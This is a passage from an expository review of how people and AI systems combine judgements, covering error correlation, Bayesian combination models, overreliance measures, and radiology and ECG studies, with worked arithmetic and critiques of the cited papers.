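The dominance trap may still exist elsewhere. These clinicians had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which probably made them less likely to defer to it. The hospital radiologists described earlier rejected a falling share of their embolism detector's flags over two years, and such a decline could turn into a trap. To test for one, researchers could give the same readers AI systems of different accuracy and see whether the readers keep fewer of their correct judgements when the AI is more accurate.

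The term "correction" can also overstate the AI's contribution. In the ulcerative-colitis study, the team got 70 more cases right than the clinicians alone. Only 33 of these came from the excess of 011 cases over 100 cases, and the other 37 came from the excess of 001 over 110. In the 001 and 110 patterns, the AI was wrong whenever the clinician was, so its answer can't have pointed the clinician to the right one. A second look at the case may have helped. A control group that looked twice without AI would show how much a second look helps.

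### How far to trust the counts

Five of the seven AI systems were simulated, so the researchers decided what the AI would say. In the ECG study, they made its first five diagnoses correct to avoid putting readers off. A real system may fail on different cases, and its errors may be easier or harder to spot. All the studies predate 2025, and none used a language model. The percentages therefore describe how clinicians treated older or simulated systems, though the arithmetic applies to any AI.

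Some of the totals don't match the descriptions of the studies. Campagner and colleagues describe 12 radiologists reading 120 knee scans, which would give 1,440 decisions, but they count 1,548. They describe 21 people reading 20 ECGs, or 420 decisions, but count 840. The ECG total may be double because, according to the 2023 paper, these readers gave one decision after seeing the AI's diagnosis and another after seeing its explanation. For the spinal study they describe 7 orthopaedists and 12 images, or 84 decisions, but count 288. That total matches the 16 orthopaedists and 18 images reported in *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025). The knee total remains unexplained, since the 14 radiologists reported in the 2025 paper would give 1,680 decisions.

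A more basic objection is that the inequalities don't predict anything. They can only be used to check whether a team had synergy once someone has counted the cases. Campagner and colleagues describe the ulcerative-colitis result as empirical validation of their first theorem, but no result could have contradicted the theorem, because it follows from the definitions. The counts are still useful for finding what a team should improve. They show that the knee team needed to take good advice more often, and that training it to resist bad advice would have gained little.

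To predict the result for a new team, one needs some quantity that carries over from old cases. *Five Degrees of Separation* offers a formula for teams in which the person judges first:

team accuracy = *ha* + [*h*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*a*] × *r*

Here *h* and *a* are the accuracies of the person and the AI when each works alone, and *r* measures how appropriately the person relies on the AI. If their errors are unrelated, *ha* is the chance that both are right and the bracketed term is the chance that exactly one is. With the published values, the formula gives 70% for the knee study, where the team scored 77%. It is off by 7 to 13 percentage points in three of the paper's four studies.

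The problem is with *r*, which should be the share of disagreements that the team settles correctly. The paper's measure, 0.27 for the knee study, also counts changes in confidence. The actual share was 248 of 507, or 49%, which gives a prediction of 78%, but nobody could have known that share without observing the team at work. The paper reports that its formulas correctly identified the most accurate of five working arrangements in all four studies, although it measured *r* in the same studies.

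The method also needs a recorded first judgement. When people see the AI's answer straight away, the first digit is missing, and asking them for a first judgement may change how they decide. The method therefore can't sort the decisions of some successful teams into the eight patterns. In *Five Degrees of Separation*, for example, the knee radiologists scored 84% on cases where they saw the AI's answer first, compared with the AI's 80%.

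Even without the first digit, the team can be compared with the AI, because 001 + 101 is the number of AI errors that the team avoided, and 010 + 110 is the number of cases that the AI got right and the team got wrong. Comparing the team with the person then requires a separate group, or separate cases, without AI.

Even all three digits don't always show whether someone relied on the AI. A radiologist in pattern 111 may have found the AI's agreement reassuring or may have ignored it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore measures reliance only in the four patterns where the first judgement and the advice differ.

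Pooled totals can also mislead, because they can combine people and conditions that behave differently. For half of the knee scans, the AI's diagnosis came with a heat map of the areas that had influenced it. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* reports that radiologists who judged first were 84% to 85% accurate without the heat map and 73% to 80% accurate with it. The team may therefore have had synergy only when there was no heat map, though with only 12 radiologists the difference was not statistically significant. These figures average about 81%, compared with 77% in the later counts, so even the conclusion that the knee team lacked synergy is uncertain.

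In the ECG study, the average gain combines different results for novices and experts. When participants judged first and saw no explanation, novices improved from 45% to 63% with the AI's help and experts only from 66% to 68%, so a hospital staffed by experts would learn little from the pooled gain.

A large number of decisions can also come from very few cases. The spinal counts include 64 decisions in which the AI was wrong. If all 16 orthopaedists saw the same AI outputs, the evidence that this team could catch the AI's errors comes from only four X-rays.

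## Predicting team accuracy from shared errors

One can estimate how accurate a person and an AI could be as a team before they have worked together. The estimate starts from how often both are wrong when they answer the same cases separately.

Suppose a person and an AI are each right on 80 of 100 cases. If they give the same wrong answers to the same 20 cases, comparing their answers can't help. If they are wrong on different cases, they disagree on 40 cases, and one of them is right every time. Always choosing the right answer would then give a score of 100, but choosing by coin toss when they disagree would still give only 80 on average. To improve on 80, the team needs some sign of who is right. The usual sign is confidence, which helps if each party tends to be less sure when it is wrong.

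### From hidden scores to a combined answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a model in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. Two judges sort images into categories such as bear, boat and oven without seeing each other's answers, and a computer combines their answers.

In the model, each judge has a hidden, or *latent*, score for every possible label. The true label scores higher on average than the others, but random noise can push a wrong label to the top. A judge's *signal strength* is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of the noise. It is written *aH* for the person and *aM* for the AI.

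The person and the AI can share noise. If a blurred image of a bear looks like a dog to the person, it may to the AI too, which raises both scores for "dog". The latent correlation ρ measures how strongly the two judges' noise is correlated.

The model then turns the scores into answers. The AI reports a probability for every label. A person can't reasonably do that for 16 labels, so they name one, usually the label with the highest score, and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. The model uses cut-off points to turn the hidden score into a confidence rating and allows some randomness in both the choice and the rating.

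Finally, the computer works backwards from answers to labels. It uses images with known labels to estimate the strengths, the correlation and the cut-offs. For a new image it applies Bayes' rule:

probability of a label given the answers ∝ probability of the answers given that label × prior probability of the label

A label becomes more probable the better it explains what both judges reported. Since nobody observes the person's scores, the program draws many plausible sets of scores, parameters and labels. The probability that the image shows a bear is the share of draws in which the label is "bear".

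An example with two labels shows the effect of the correlation ρ. Suppose both strengths are 1 and we could see the scores. The person's scores favour "cat" by 0.5, and the AI's favour "dog" by 1.5. The person's scores alone would make "cat" 62% likely, and the AI's alone would make "dog" 82% likely. Combined, they make "dog" 67% likely if ρ is 0.4 and 64% likely if ρ is 0.7.

### How much a second judge adds

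With noise of unit variance, an ideal combination of the two judges is as accurate as a single judge of strength

*r* = √[(*aH*² + *aM*² − 2ρ·*aH*·*aM*) / (1 − ρ²)]

With two labels, accuracy is Φ(*r*/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The same *r* gives a lower accuracy when there are more labels, because the true label must score higher than each of the others.

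Two judges of strength 1 are each right Φ(1/√2) = 76.0% of the time. If ρ = 0.7, *r* is √(2/1.7) = 1.085 and the pair's accuracy is 77.8%. If ρ = 0.4, *r* is 1.195 and the pair's accuracy is 80.1%. The next table breaks down these results.

| Latent correlation ρ | Correlation between errors | How often the judges disagree | Combiner right when they disagree | Pair's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
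| 0 | 0 | 36% | 72% | 84.1% |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 28% | 65% | 80.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.47 | 19% | 59% | 77.8% |
| 1 | 1 | never | – | 76.0% |

Correlation lowers team accuracy in two ways. The judges disagree less often, so the combiner has fewer chances to fix an error, and when they do disagree, their confidence is a less reliable guide to who is right. The second column is the error correlation used elsewhere in this reference, which is lower than ρ because it only records whether each judge was right or wrong. Mistaking it for ρ can make a pair look much more independent than it is.

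An ideal combiner never does worse than its better member. If the person is the stronger judge, some algebra gives

*r*² − *aH*² = (*aM* − ρ·*aH*)² / (1 − ρ²)

The right-hand side is a square divided by a positive number, so it can't be negative. It is zero exactly when the weaker strength equals ρ times the stronger, which means *aM* = ρ·*aH* if the human is stronger and *aH* = ρ·*aM* if the AI is stronger.

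When the person's and the AI's errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.4 and the person has strength 1 (76.0% accurate alone), an AI of strength 0.4 (61% accurate alone) adds nothing to the team's accuracy. An AI of strength 0.7 (69% accurate alone) raises it to 77.2%.

The formula also gives a gain when the weaker judge's strength falls below the zero point. The combiner then treats the weaker judge's support for a label as evidence against it. This works like a second microphone beside an engine, which picks up little speech but records noise that can be subtracted from the main recording. With ρ = 0.7, a partner of strength 0.3 raises the pair's accuracy to 79.1%, more than an equal partner does. This gain would be hard to achieve in practice because the combiner needs the judges' actual scores and accurate values for their strengths and correlation. A person who gives only a label and one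 of three confidence ratings provides much less information.

### The image experiment

Steyvers and colleagues tested the model on 1,200 photographs in 16 categories, each distorted at four levels of noise to make 4,800 images. They collected 28,997 classifications from 145 people, with at least six for each image. The AI systems were five image classifiers, each retrained to four different degrees on the distorted images.

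The estimated latent correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. On some distorted pictures, nearly every person was wrong but few classifiers were, and on others the reverse was true.

Confidence ratings improved the combined accuracy. On the most distorted images, combining the person's and the classifier's labels alone gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding the person's confidence ratings raised this to 68.6%, and adding the classifier's probabilities instead raised it to 70.7%. With both, plus a correction for the categories each judge tended to confuse, accuracy reached 74.8%.

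The main test covered 320 comparisons, crossing four noise levels, four degrees of retraining and 20 pairings of classifiers. A comparison counted as a success if the mixed pair beat both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers. This criterion helps decide whether to get a second opinion from a person or a classifier. It differs from the test for synergy, which compares the team with one person alone and one AI alone.

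In the model, this test is also harder to pass than the test for synergy, since a second person usually helps the first. Steyvers and colleagues found that mixed pairs passed only when the person and the classifier were similarly accurate. For example, with two labels and the correlations they used for their predictions (0.33 for a mixed pair, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two classifiers), the formula implies that a person who is right 76% of the time needs an AI that is right between 71% and 84% of the time for the pair to pass. If the person and AI are uncorrelated, the range widens to between 63% and 96%. A pair outside the range may still have synergy.

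A simpler method gives similar benefits. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used logistic regression, which adds up evidence for one of two options:

evidence = constant + *bH* × person's signed confidence + *bM* × AI's signed confidence

A judge's confidence counts as positive if they prefer the first option and negative if they prefer the second. The weights *bH* and *bM* come from past cases and reflect each judge's accuracy and how well their confidence tracks it. When the task was to tell real neuroscience abstracts from versions with altered results, adding one of 171 human experts improved every team of one to three Llama 2 language models, even though the models alone were slightly better than the experts.

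Yáñez and colleagues report that their method ran in seconds, while the Bayesian model would have needed 12 to 13 days. They also report that their method was more accurate on the teams where both applied. They chose test cases on which people and models were fairly close in accuracy, because a large gap can rule out a gain from combining them. Llama 2 is now several generations old.

### What fixed rules cannot achieve

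Both methods learn how to combine the judges from cases with known answers. Two theoretical results show why that matters.

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into types and give each party a constant average loss on each type. The combined loss on a type is a weighted average of the person's and the AI's. They prove that synergy is impossible if the weight on the person is the same for every type, if neither party's loss varies across types, or if one party is at least as good as the other on every type. The first result holds because a constant weight makes the team's overall loss a weighted average of *H* and *A*, which can't be lower than both.

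One of their examples has two equally common types of case, and the team achieves synergy:

| | Person's loss | AI's loss | Weight on the person | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

When the AI has the lower average loss, the team beats it exactly when the covariance between the weight on the person and the AI's disadvantage (its loss minus the person's) exceeds (*H* − *A*) × the average weight. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Here the covariance is 0.175, and (*H* − *A*) × the average weight is 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125. The difference, 0.05, is how much lower the team's average loss is than the AI's.

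A person and an AI can have synergy even when both do worse on the same cases. In another of the paper's examples, the person's losses are 1.48 on type 1 and 0.02 on type 2, and the AI's are 0.53 and 0.47. With the same weights, the average combined loss is again 0.45. Synergy depends on the gap between their losses changing from one type to the other and on the weights changing with it.

These results assume that, for each type of case, the team's loss lies between the person's loss and the AI's. This excludes errors that cancel. For example, if the person predicts that a patient will stay in hospital for eight days, the AI predicts twelve, and the patient stays for ten, the average of the two predictions is exactly right although both were wrong. The results do not contradict the Steyvers model, which gives two equal judges equal weight. In that model, the team adds up the judges' scores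 and follows the more confident one when they disagree, so the person's influence on the answer still varies from case to case.

Donahue and colleagues show that, in this framework, a team with synergy must do worse than the unaided person on at least one type of case. If the team did better on every type, the AI would have to be better than the person on every type, and then the team could not beat the AI. In the table, the loss on type 2 rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If those cases come mostly from one group of patients, the AI makes that group worse off.

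Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for combining two perfectly calibrated forecasts will sometimes do worse than both forecasters, unless it essentially always follows the same one. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if, when it says that 80% of a group of patients are ill, exactly 80% are.

A small example makes the result less mysterious. Suppose a clinic sees 17 patients:

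| Patients | Truth | Person's estimate that they are ill | AI's estimate that they are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | healthy | 80% | 40% |
| 12 | ill | 80% | 100% |
| 2 | ill | 100% | 40% |

It then sees another 17 with the same pattern but the two parties' estimates swapped. Both parties are calibrated, and each alone misclassifies 5 of the 34 patients. Following the more confident party or averaging the two estimates produces 6 errors, because either rule classifies all six healthy patients as ill. Yet someone who had seen enough of these patients would learn that those given 80% by one party and 40% by the other are healthy, and could classify all 34 correctly.

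Calibration describes each forecaster separately, so it can't be used to work out how often a person's 80% predictions are right when the AI has said 40%. The exception is complete certainty, because a calibrated forecaster's 100% predictions are always right. A team could therefore let one party decide by default and let the other overrule it only when certain, which would never lower the team's accuracy. That guarantee doesn't hold even at 95%, so the rule is hard to use with real people or AI systems.

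The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that averaging usually fails. It also concerns how many classifications are right or wrong. If the loss is instead the squared error of the probability, averaging never does worse than the worse forecaster. Peng and colleagues identify two ways to get better results on classifications. One is for the parties' errors to be independent, which we can't assume for a person and an AI. The other is to collect data on how the two behave together. The Steyvers model uses such data, and its estimates hold only as long as new cases resemble the ones it was fitted to.

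### Is there a critical correlation?

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, the signal-detection paper from May 2026, makes the stronger claim that above a critical error correlation, no rule based on answers and confidence can beat the better party. For two equally accurate parties, it puts this limit at roughly their accuracy. Two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time and have an error correlation of 0.80 would therefore gain nothing from combining their answers and confidence.

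The formula for *r* contradicts this. For two equal judges it reduces to *r* = *a*√[2/(1 + ρ)], which is greater than *a* whenever ρ is below 1. In the radiologists' case, an error correlation of 0.80 corresponds to a latent correlation of about 0.96, and the ideal combination is right 75.2% of the time. That gain is too small to matter, but it shows that the benefit shrinks gradually, without a cut-off. The paper assumes the same kind of normally distributed scores, which a rule can recover from the judges' stated confidence, so different assumptions about the judges don't explain the contradiction.

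Two of the paper's formulas also give impossible values. When both parties have accuracy *a*, the equation for the limit becomes *a*²/(1 − *a*), which is 2.25 at 75% accuracy, though no correlation can exceed 1. A footnote restricts the equation to parties close to chance, but those in the radiologist example are not. Another formula gives the largest possible gain with uncorrelated errors as the better party's error rate times Φ(*d*/√2), where *d* is how well the less sensitive party can tell the two answers apart. If neither party can tell them apart, *d* is zero and each is right half the time by guessing. The formula still gives a gain of 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percentage points, so the team would be right 75% of the time.

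The paper reports that pairs below its limit gained 4.2 points on average, while pairs above it gained 0.3, with an interval that includes zero. The same contrast would appear if the gain shrank steadily as correlation rose, so these data don't establish a limit. A similar limit does exist when one party is stronger than the other and the combiner never counts the weaker party's score against a label. In that case, once the correlation ρ reaches the ratio of the weaker party's strength to the stronger party's, the combiner can do no better than to ignore the weaker party.

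### Do people and language models err on the same cases?

The correlation of about 0.4 comes from old image classifiers. The closest recent measurement for language models is in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), which compared the success rates of people and two open-weight models on each of 400 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. To solve a puzzle, one must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The models were Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, the second at three levels of reasoning effort.

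The rank correlation between people and each model set-up was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between the model set-ups. People and models therefore tended to fail on different puzzles. These figures compare success rates averaged over many people, so they are not estimates of ρ. One person's errors on single attempts would probably correlate less with a model's, because luck plays a larger part.

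When people and models failed on the same puzzle, their mistakes had much in common. The most common mistake for both was picking the wrong feature, such as recolouring the rightmost shape when the rule was to recolour the rarest. LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors. The classifiers did little better than chance on errors from the two set-ups that were more accurate than people. Similar mistakes are a problem for a team because identical wrong answers look like confirmation, while differing answers show that at least one is wrong.

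Other studies find that what is difficult for humans is a poor guide to what is difficult for models. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of automatic marking, found that disagreement between human markers on a question did not reliably predict that language models would mark it badly. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives an example from a Japanese quiz, where 67% of people correctly answered "lantern" but GPT-4o often said "torch". Across 19 combinations of task and language, *HUME* (2025) found a moderate correlation of 0.52 between human and model scores, and 0.47 for GPT-5. These correlations compare difficulty across tasks, but a team needs to know which individual cases within a task are hard for both.

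*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), however, changed single words in everyday reasoning problems and found that people and language models made similar errors. Both could work out when soup would get warmer, but did worse when the soup was standing on a table and should get colder. People and models may share more errors on problems where a familiar phrase suggests the wrong answer.

The evidence of shared errors is clearer between language models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that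 more accurate models make more similar errors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. The paper defines error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1 on this measure without sharing any mistaken belief, so part of the 0.77 reflects the uncertainty of the events. There is only weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that the models inherited human biases. It relies on averages for five categories of question, and the similarity was unstable, at 0.87 for questions resolved before ChatGPT appeared and -0.28 for later ones.

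A team may also need the AI to judge which cases people find hard, for example when the AI decides which cases to hand over. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that GPT-5's estimates of how difficult exam questions are for students correlated only 0.34 with the real difficulty, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models' estimates were closer to each other than to the students' results.

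On balance, the 2025 and 2026 measurements suggest that a person is a more independent check on a language model than a second language model. None estimates ρ for a current frontier model. Estimating it would require individual people and the model to judge the same cases and state their confidence.

A low correlation helps less when the AI is much more accurate than the person. For example, if the person is right 76.0% of the time and the AI 92.1% on a choice between two labels, with ρ = 0.3, the ideal combination is right 92.6% of the time. With no correlation, it would be right 94.3% of the time. These figures assume that the person trails the AI by the same amount on every kind of case. If the person is better than the AI on a recognisable kind of case, as in the first example from Donahue and colleagues, the gain can be larger, because a combiner can give the person more weight on those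 cases.

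## How people weigh AI advice

Unlike the ideal combiner in the previous section, people who get advice from an AI often do worse than the AI would alone, and some do worse than they would have done without it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, describe the effect of AI advice with an equation:

person's loss alone − person's loss with AI = information added − distortion

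The information added is how far the loss would fall if the person used the advice perfectly. The distortion is the extra loss from using it imperfectly. The equation holds exactly for squared error and some other common losses. It implies that advice does harm whenever the distortion exceeds the information added.

How much an AI adds to a person's judgment can differ greatly from how accurate it is alone. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones. After one flag, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5%, which is too low to justify a risky treatment. If their errors are independent, two flags raise it to 83.1%, which is much more useful for deciding whom to treat. However, an AI that reads X-rays accurately may add nothing for an expert who has seen the same X-ray.

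### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues study one source of distortion, *correlation neglect*, in which people treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own even when both rest on the same evidence.

The effect is easiest to see in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 73% has log-odds of 1. For someone who starts at 50%, the log-odds from independent pieces of evidence add up. Suppose a doctor and an AI read the same blood test and each arrives at log-odds of 1 that the patient is ill. The AI's opinion gives the doctor no new information, so her estimate should stay at 73%. If she treats it as separate evidence, she gets log-odds of 2, or 88%.

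Here the doctor is overconfident but still right about which answer is more likely. Double counting does more harm when she knows something the AI doesn't. Suppose she has also examined the patient, and the examination gives log-odds of −1.5. Her total, including the blood test, is −0.5, so she should put the chance of illness at 38%. If she then adds the AI's opinion, she counts the blood test twice, and it outweighs the examination. Her total becomes 0.5, and she puts the chance at 62%.

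Amin and colleagues define *overlap* as the share of the AI's information that the person already has. If an AI draws on ten equally informative facts and a doctor knows seven of them, the overlap is 0.7. When the person and the AI are equally precise, overlap equals the correlation between their errors.

In their main model, the task is to estimate a number, such as how many days a patient will stay in hospital. Each source of information has a precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Let τ0 be the precision of a guess based on typical cases, τH the precision of the person's information and τA that of the AI's. Let *S* be the sum of all three and *q* the overlap. A person who ignores the overlap then has an average squared error of

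loss with AI = 1/*S* + 2*q*τA/*S*²

The loss would be 1/*S* if the two sources were independent, and the second term is the loss added by their overlap. The table uses an overlap of 0.7 and sets τ0 and τH to 1, so the loss for the person alone is always 0.500.

| AI's precision | AI's loss alone | Information added | Distortion | Person's loss with AI | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.014 | 0.026 | 0.512 | Impairment |
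| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.489 | Complementarity |
| 1.4 | 0.417 | 0.084 | 0.047 | 0.464 | Automation |

(Small mismatches come from rounding.) In *impairment*, the person does worse with the AI than without it. *Complementarity* means synergy, and in *automation* the AI alone does best. The fourth regime, *augmentation*, includes the last two rows because the AI helps the person in both.

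If the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI helps. For example, with an overlap of 0.2, the weakest AI in the table would lower the person's loss to 0.432. Above one half, the AI helps only if its precision exceeds (τ0 + τH)(2*q* − 1), which is 0.8 in the table. Synergy becomes impossible once the overlap reaches ½ + τH/[2(τ0 + τH)], which is 0.75 here.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better option if AI keeps improving while people keep using it in the same way. But in their model, the AI must first become more precise than the person, and the information it can reach limits its precision. If the most useful facts about a patient never enter the record, the AI may never surpass the doctor. They also argue that overlap stays roughly constant within a field as AI improves, because newer models draw more facts from the same sources. That is plausible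 when the supply of data is fixed, but not when an AI gains new sensors or records. They leave measuring overlap to future work, so nobody has yet tested these thresholds on real teams.

### What radiologists did with an AI's predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how experts combine an AI's predictions with their own judgement. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients under four conditions, with or without the patient's clinical history and with or without the AI's predictions. For each possible abnormality, the radiologists gave a probability and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The study used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer, since most of the abnormalities have no definitive test.

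The AI was an image model from 2019 that did not use clinical histories. Its score was the chance that it would give a randomly chosen patient with the abnormality a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5. The AI scored 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's and the radiologists' probabilities scored 0.88, so using both could improve on the AI alone.

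The radiologists did not achieve this gain. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their probability estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, which suggests that they had useful information the AI lacked.

The average combined positive and negative effects. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and worse when its prediction was in the middle of the range. Radiologists who had been unsure also did better with the AI, while those who had been confident that nothing was wrong did worse.

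To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues used the 68 radiologists who had read the same cases with and without the AI. They fitted a rule of this form:

log-odds with AI = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × log-odds without AI

Someone who follows Bayes' rule exactly has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that is new to them. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight (*b* = 0.26, with *d* = 0.88). They also behaved as if it were independent of what they had seen themselves. A version of the rule with this mistake fitted much better than versions without it.

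The two mistakes can partly cancel. If the doctor in the blood-test example used these weights, she would reach log-odds of 0.26 + 0.88 = 1.14, or 76%, which is close to the correct 73%. But if the AI's evidence were independent, the correct answer would be 88%, and she would still say 76%.

AI advice can move people in the wrong direction if they overlook that the AI used the same evidence they did. Giving the advice too little weight can't by itself explain why it did harm, because someone who moves too little in the right direction still improves. Suppose 20% of patients have some abnormality, and a radiologist who sees a shadow on an X-ray is 70% sure the patient has it. The AI, looking at the same shadow, gives 40%. If the AI usually gives a much higher figure when such a shadow is a real abnormality, its prediction should make her less sure. But if she treats the prediction as separate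 evidence, it makes her more sure, because 40% is above the 20% rate among all patients. With the estimated weights, she would go from 70% to 73%. The radiologists showed this pattern when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, raising their probabilities on average when a Bayesian would have lowered them.

These results also matter for the model of Amin and colleagues, which assumes that people give the AI's evidence its full weight. Some algebra shows that if people in that model gave the evidence only 0.26 of its proper weight, a weak AI would do harm only when the overlap exceeded 0.87, rather than 0.5. Distrusting the AI therefore protects people from double counting, but it also wastes good advice.

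Agarwal and colleagues then asked who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. They concluded that most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone. Few should go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction, although the number would be much higher if radiologists learned to combine the prediction correctly with their own information.

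This is good evidence that more information can make experts worse, but the recommendation depends on the weights staying the same. About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI, so a rule based on the average may be wrong for many of them. The falling rejection rate among the hospital radiologists described earlier suggests the weights change with experience. The best division of cases would also differ for a newer AI that reads the clinical history.

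### Following the AI too often or on the wrong cases

Weights describe how people change their beliefs, but not how much their mistakes reduce performance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures this loss by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the person's answer and the AI's.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, so exactly one of them is right each time. In 40 cases, such as those with a clear image, the AI is right 36 times. In the other 60, it is right only 24 times. Always following the AI gives 60 right answers, and never following it gives 40. An ideal decision-maker would follow the AI on the 40 clear cases and the person on the rest, and get 36 + 36 = 72 right. Choosing case by case can therefore add at most 12 right answers compared with always following the AI.

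Now suppose the person follows the AI 60 times and gets 60 answers right, no better than always following it. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow the AI 60 times would get 68 right. The person falls 12 short of the best possible score of 72. Of those 12 answers, 4 are lost by following the AI too often, which Guo and colleagues call *reliance loss*. The other 8 are lost by following it on the wrong cases, which they call *discrimination loss*. They express both as shares of the possible gain, here one third and two thirds.

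Overreliance is usually defined case by case, as accepting a wrong answer from the AI. But an ideal decision-maker would also accept some wrong answers, 4 in this example, because nobody can tell in advance that they are wrong. Guo and colleagues instead define overreliance as following the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would. This definition also avoids blaming people for choices that hardly matter, such as when both answers are about equally likely to be right.

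The two losses call for different remedies. Telling people how accurate the AI is may correct how often they follow it, but reducing discrimination loss requires some sign of which answers to trust. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission test questions with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people follow the AI too readily. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed it too often but found that this caused little of the loss. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

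The size of the discrimination loss is uncertain because it depends on how much an ideal decision-maker could have known. When every case is different, as with written questions, there are no repeated cases to learn from about when the AI is reliable. Guo and colleagues' main analysis gives an upper limit on the loss by letting the ideal decision-maker learn from the same cases it is scored on. They report that a stricter version, which groups similar cases together, supports the same conclusions. The method also requires the person's own answer, and people get no credit for finding a right answer that neither they nor the AI had suggested.

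### How much of the AI's information people use

In later work, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure what an AI could add to a person's decisions before anyone combines them:

value of the AI's output = best score from the person's decisions and the AI's output − best score from the person's decisions alone

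To estimate how much an AI could add to a person's decisions, researchers train one statistical model to predict the right answer from those decisions alone and another using both the decisions and the AI's output, then compare the models' scores. Comparing the second model with one trained only on the AI's output shows how much the person could add to the AI. For chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues found that radiologists' written reports and each of five image models contained information that the other lacked.

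An online experiment tested whether the measure predicts which AI helps people more. In it, 421 people guessed the prices of 12 houses, then revised their guesses after seeing an AI's prediction. One AI used two facts about each house that the researchers had disguised so people couldn't interpret them. The other used only facts people could understand. Both AIs had average errors of about 14%, but the first could in theory cut the error by 4.6 percentage points beyond the best use of people's own guesses, and the second by only 2.0.

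In practice, people's errors fell by 6.2 points with the first AI and 6.0 with the second. These figures can exceed the theoretical ones because people's raw guesses also contained errors that anyone could correct without new information. The first AI did better, as predicted, but by far less than the difference in information would allow. When the display highlighted the facts that gave the AI information people lacked, errors fell by 6.9 points with the first AI and 5.3 with the second. The measure gives the possible gain, but how much of it people achieve depends on how the advice is presented. The missing information was also easier to highlight here than it would be in a hospital, because the researchers had built it into the task.

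In data from an older study of faked videos, the AI's predictions alone contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. The judgements people made after seeing the AI's predictions contained only about 30%, so people wasted much of the information in those predictions.

### When a less accurate AI helps more

A person can avoid discrimination loss more easily if the AI's confidence is lower when its answer is more likely to be wrong. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. An AI that is right on 80% of cases and always gives 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the person decide which answers to reject.

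In *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Li and Steyvers (2025) define *metacognitive sensitivity* as how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence separates them no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

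In the simplest version of their model, the person is right with the same probability *h* on every case. The AI's accuracy is *a*, and *k* is the gap between its average confidence when right and when wrong, in standard deviations. The confidence is in log-odds. A rule takes the AI's answer when the AI's confidence implies that it is more likely to be right than the person, and otherwise takes the person's. The result is

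combined accuracy = *h*[*a*Φ(*r*) + (1 − *a*)Φ(*r* + *k*)] + *a*[1 − Φ(*r*)]

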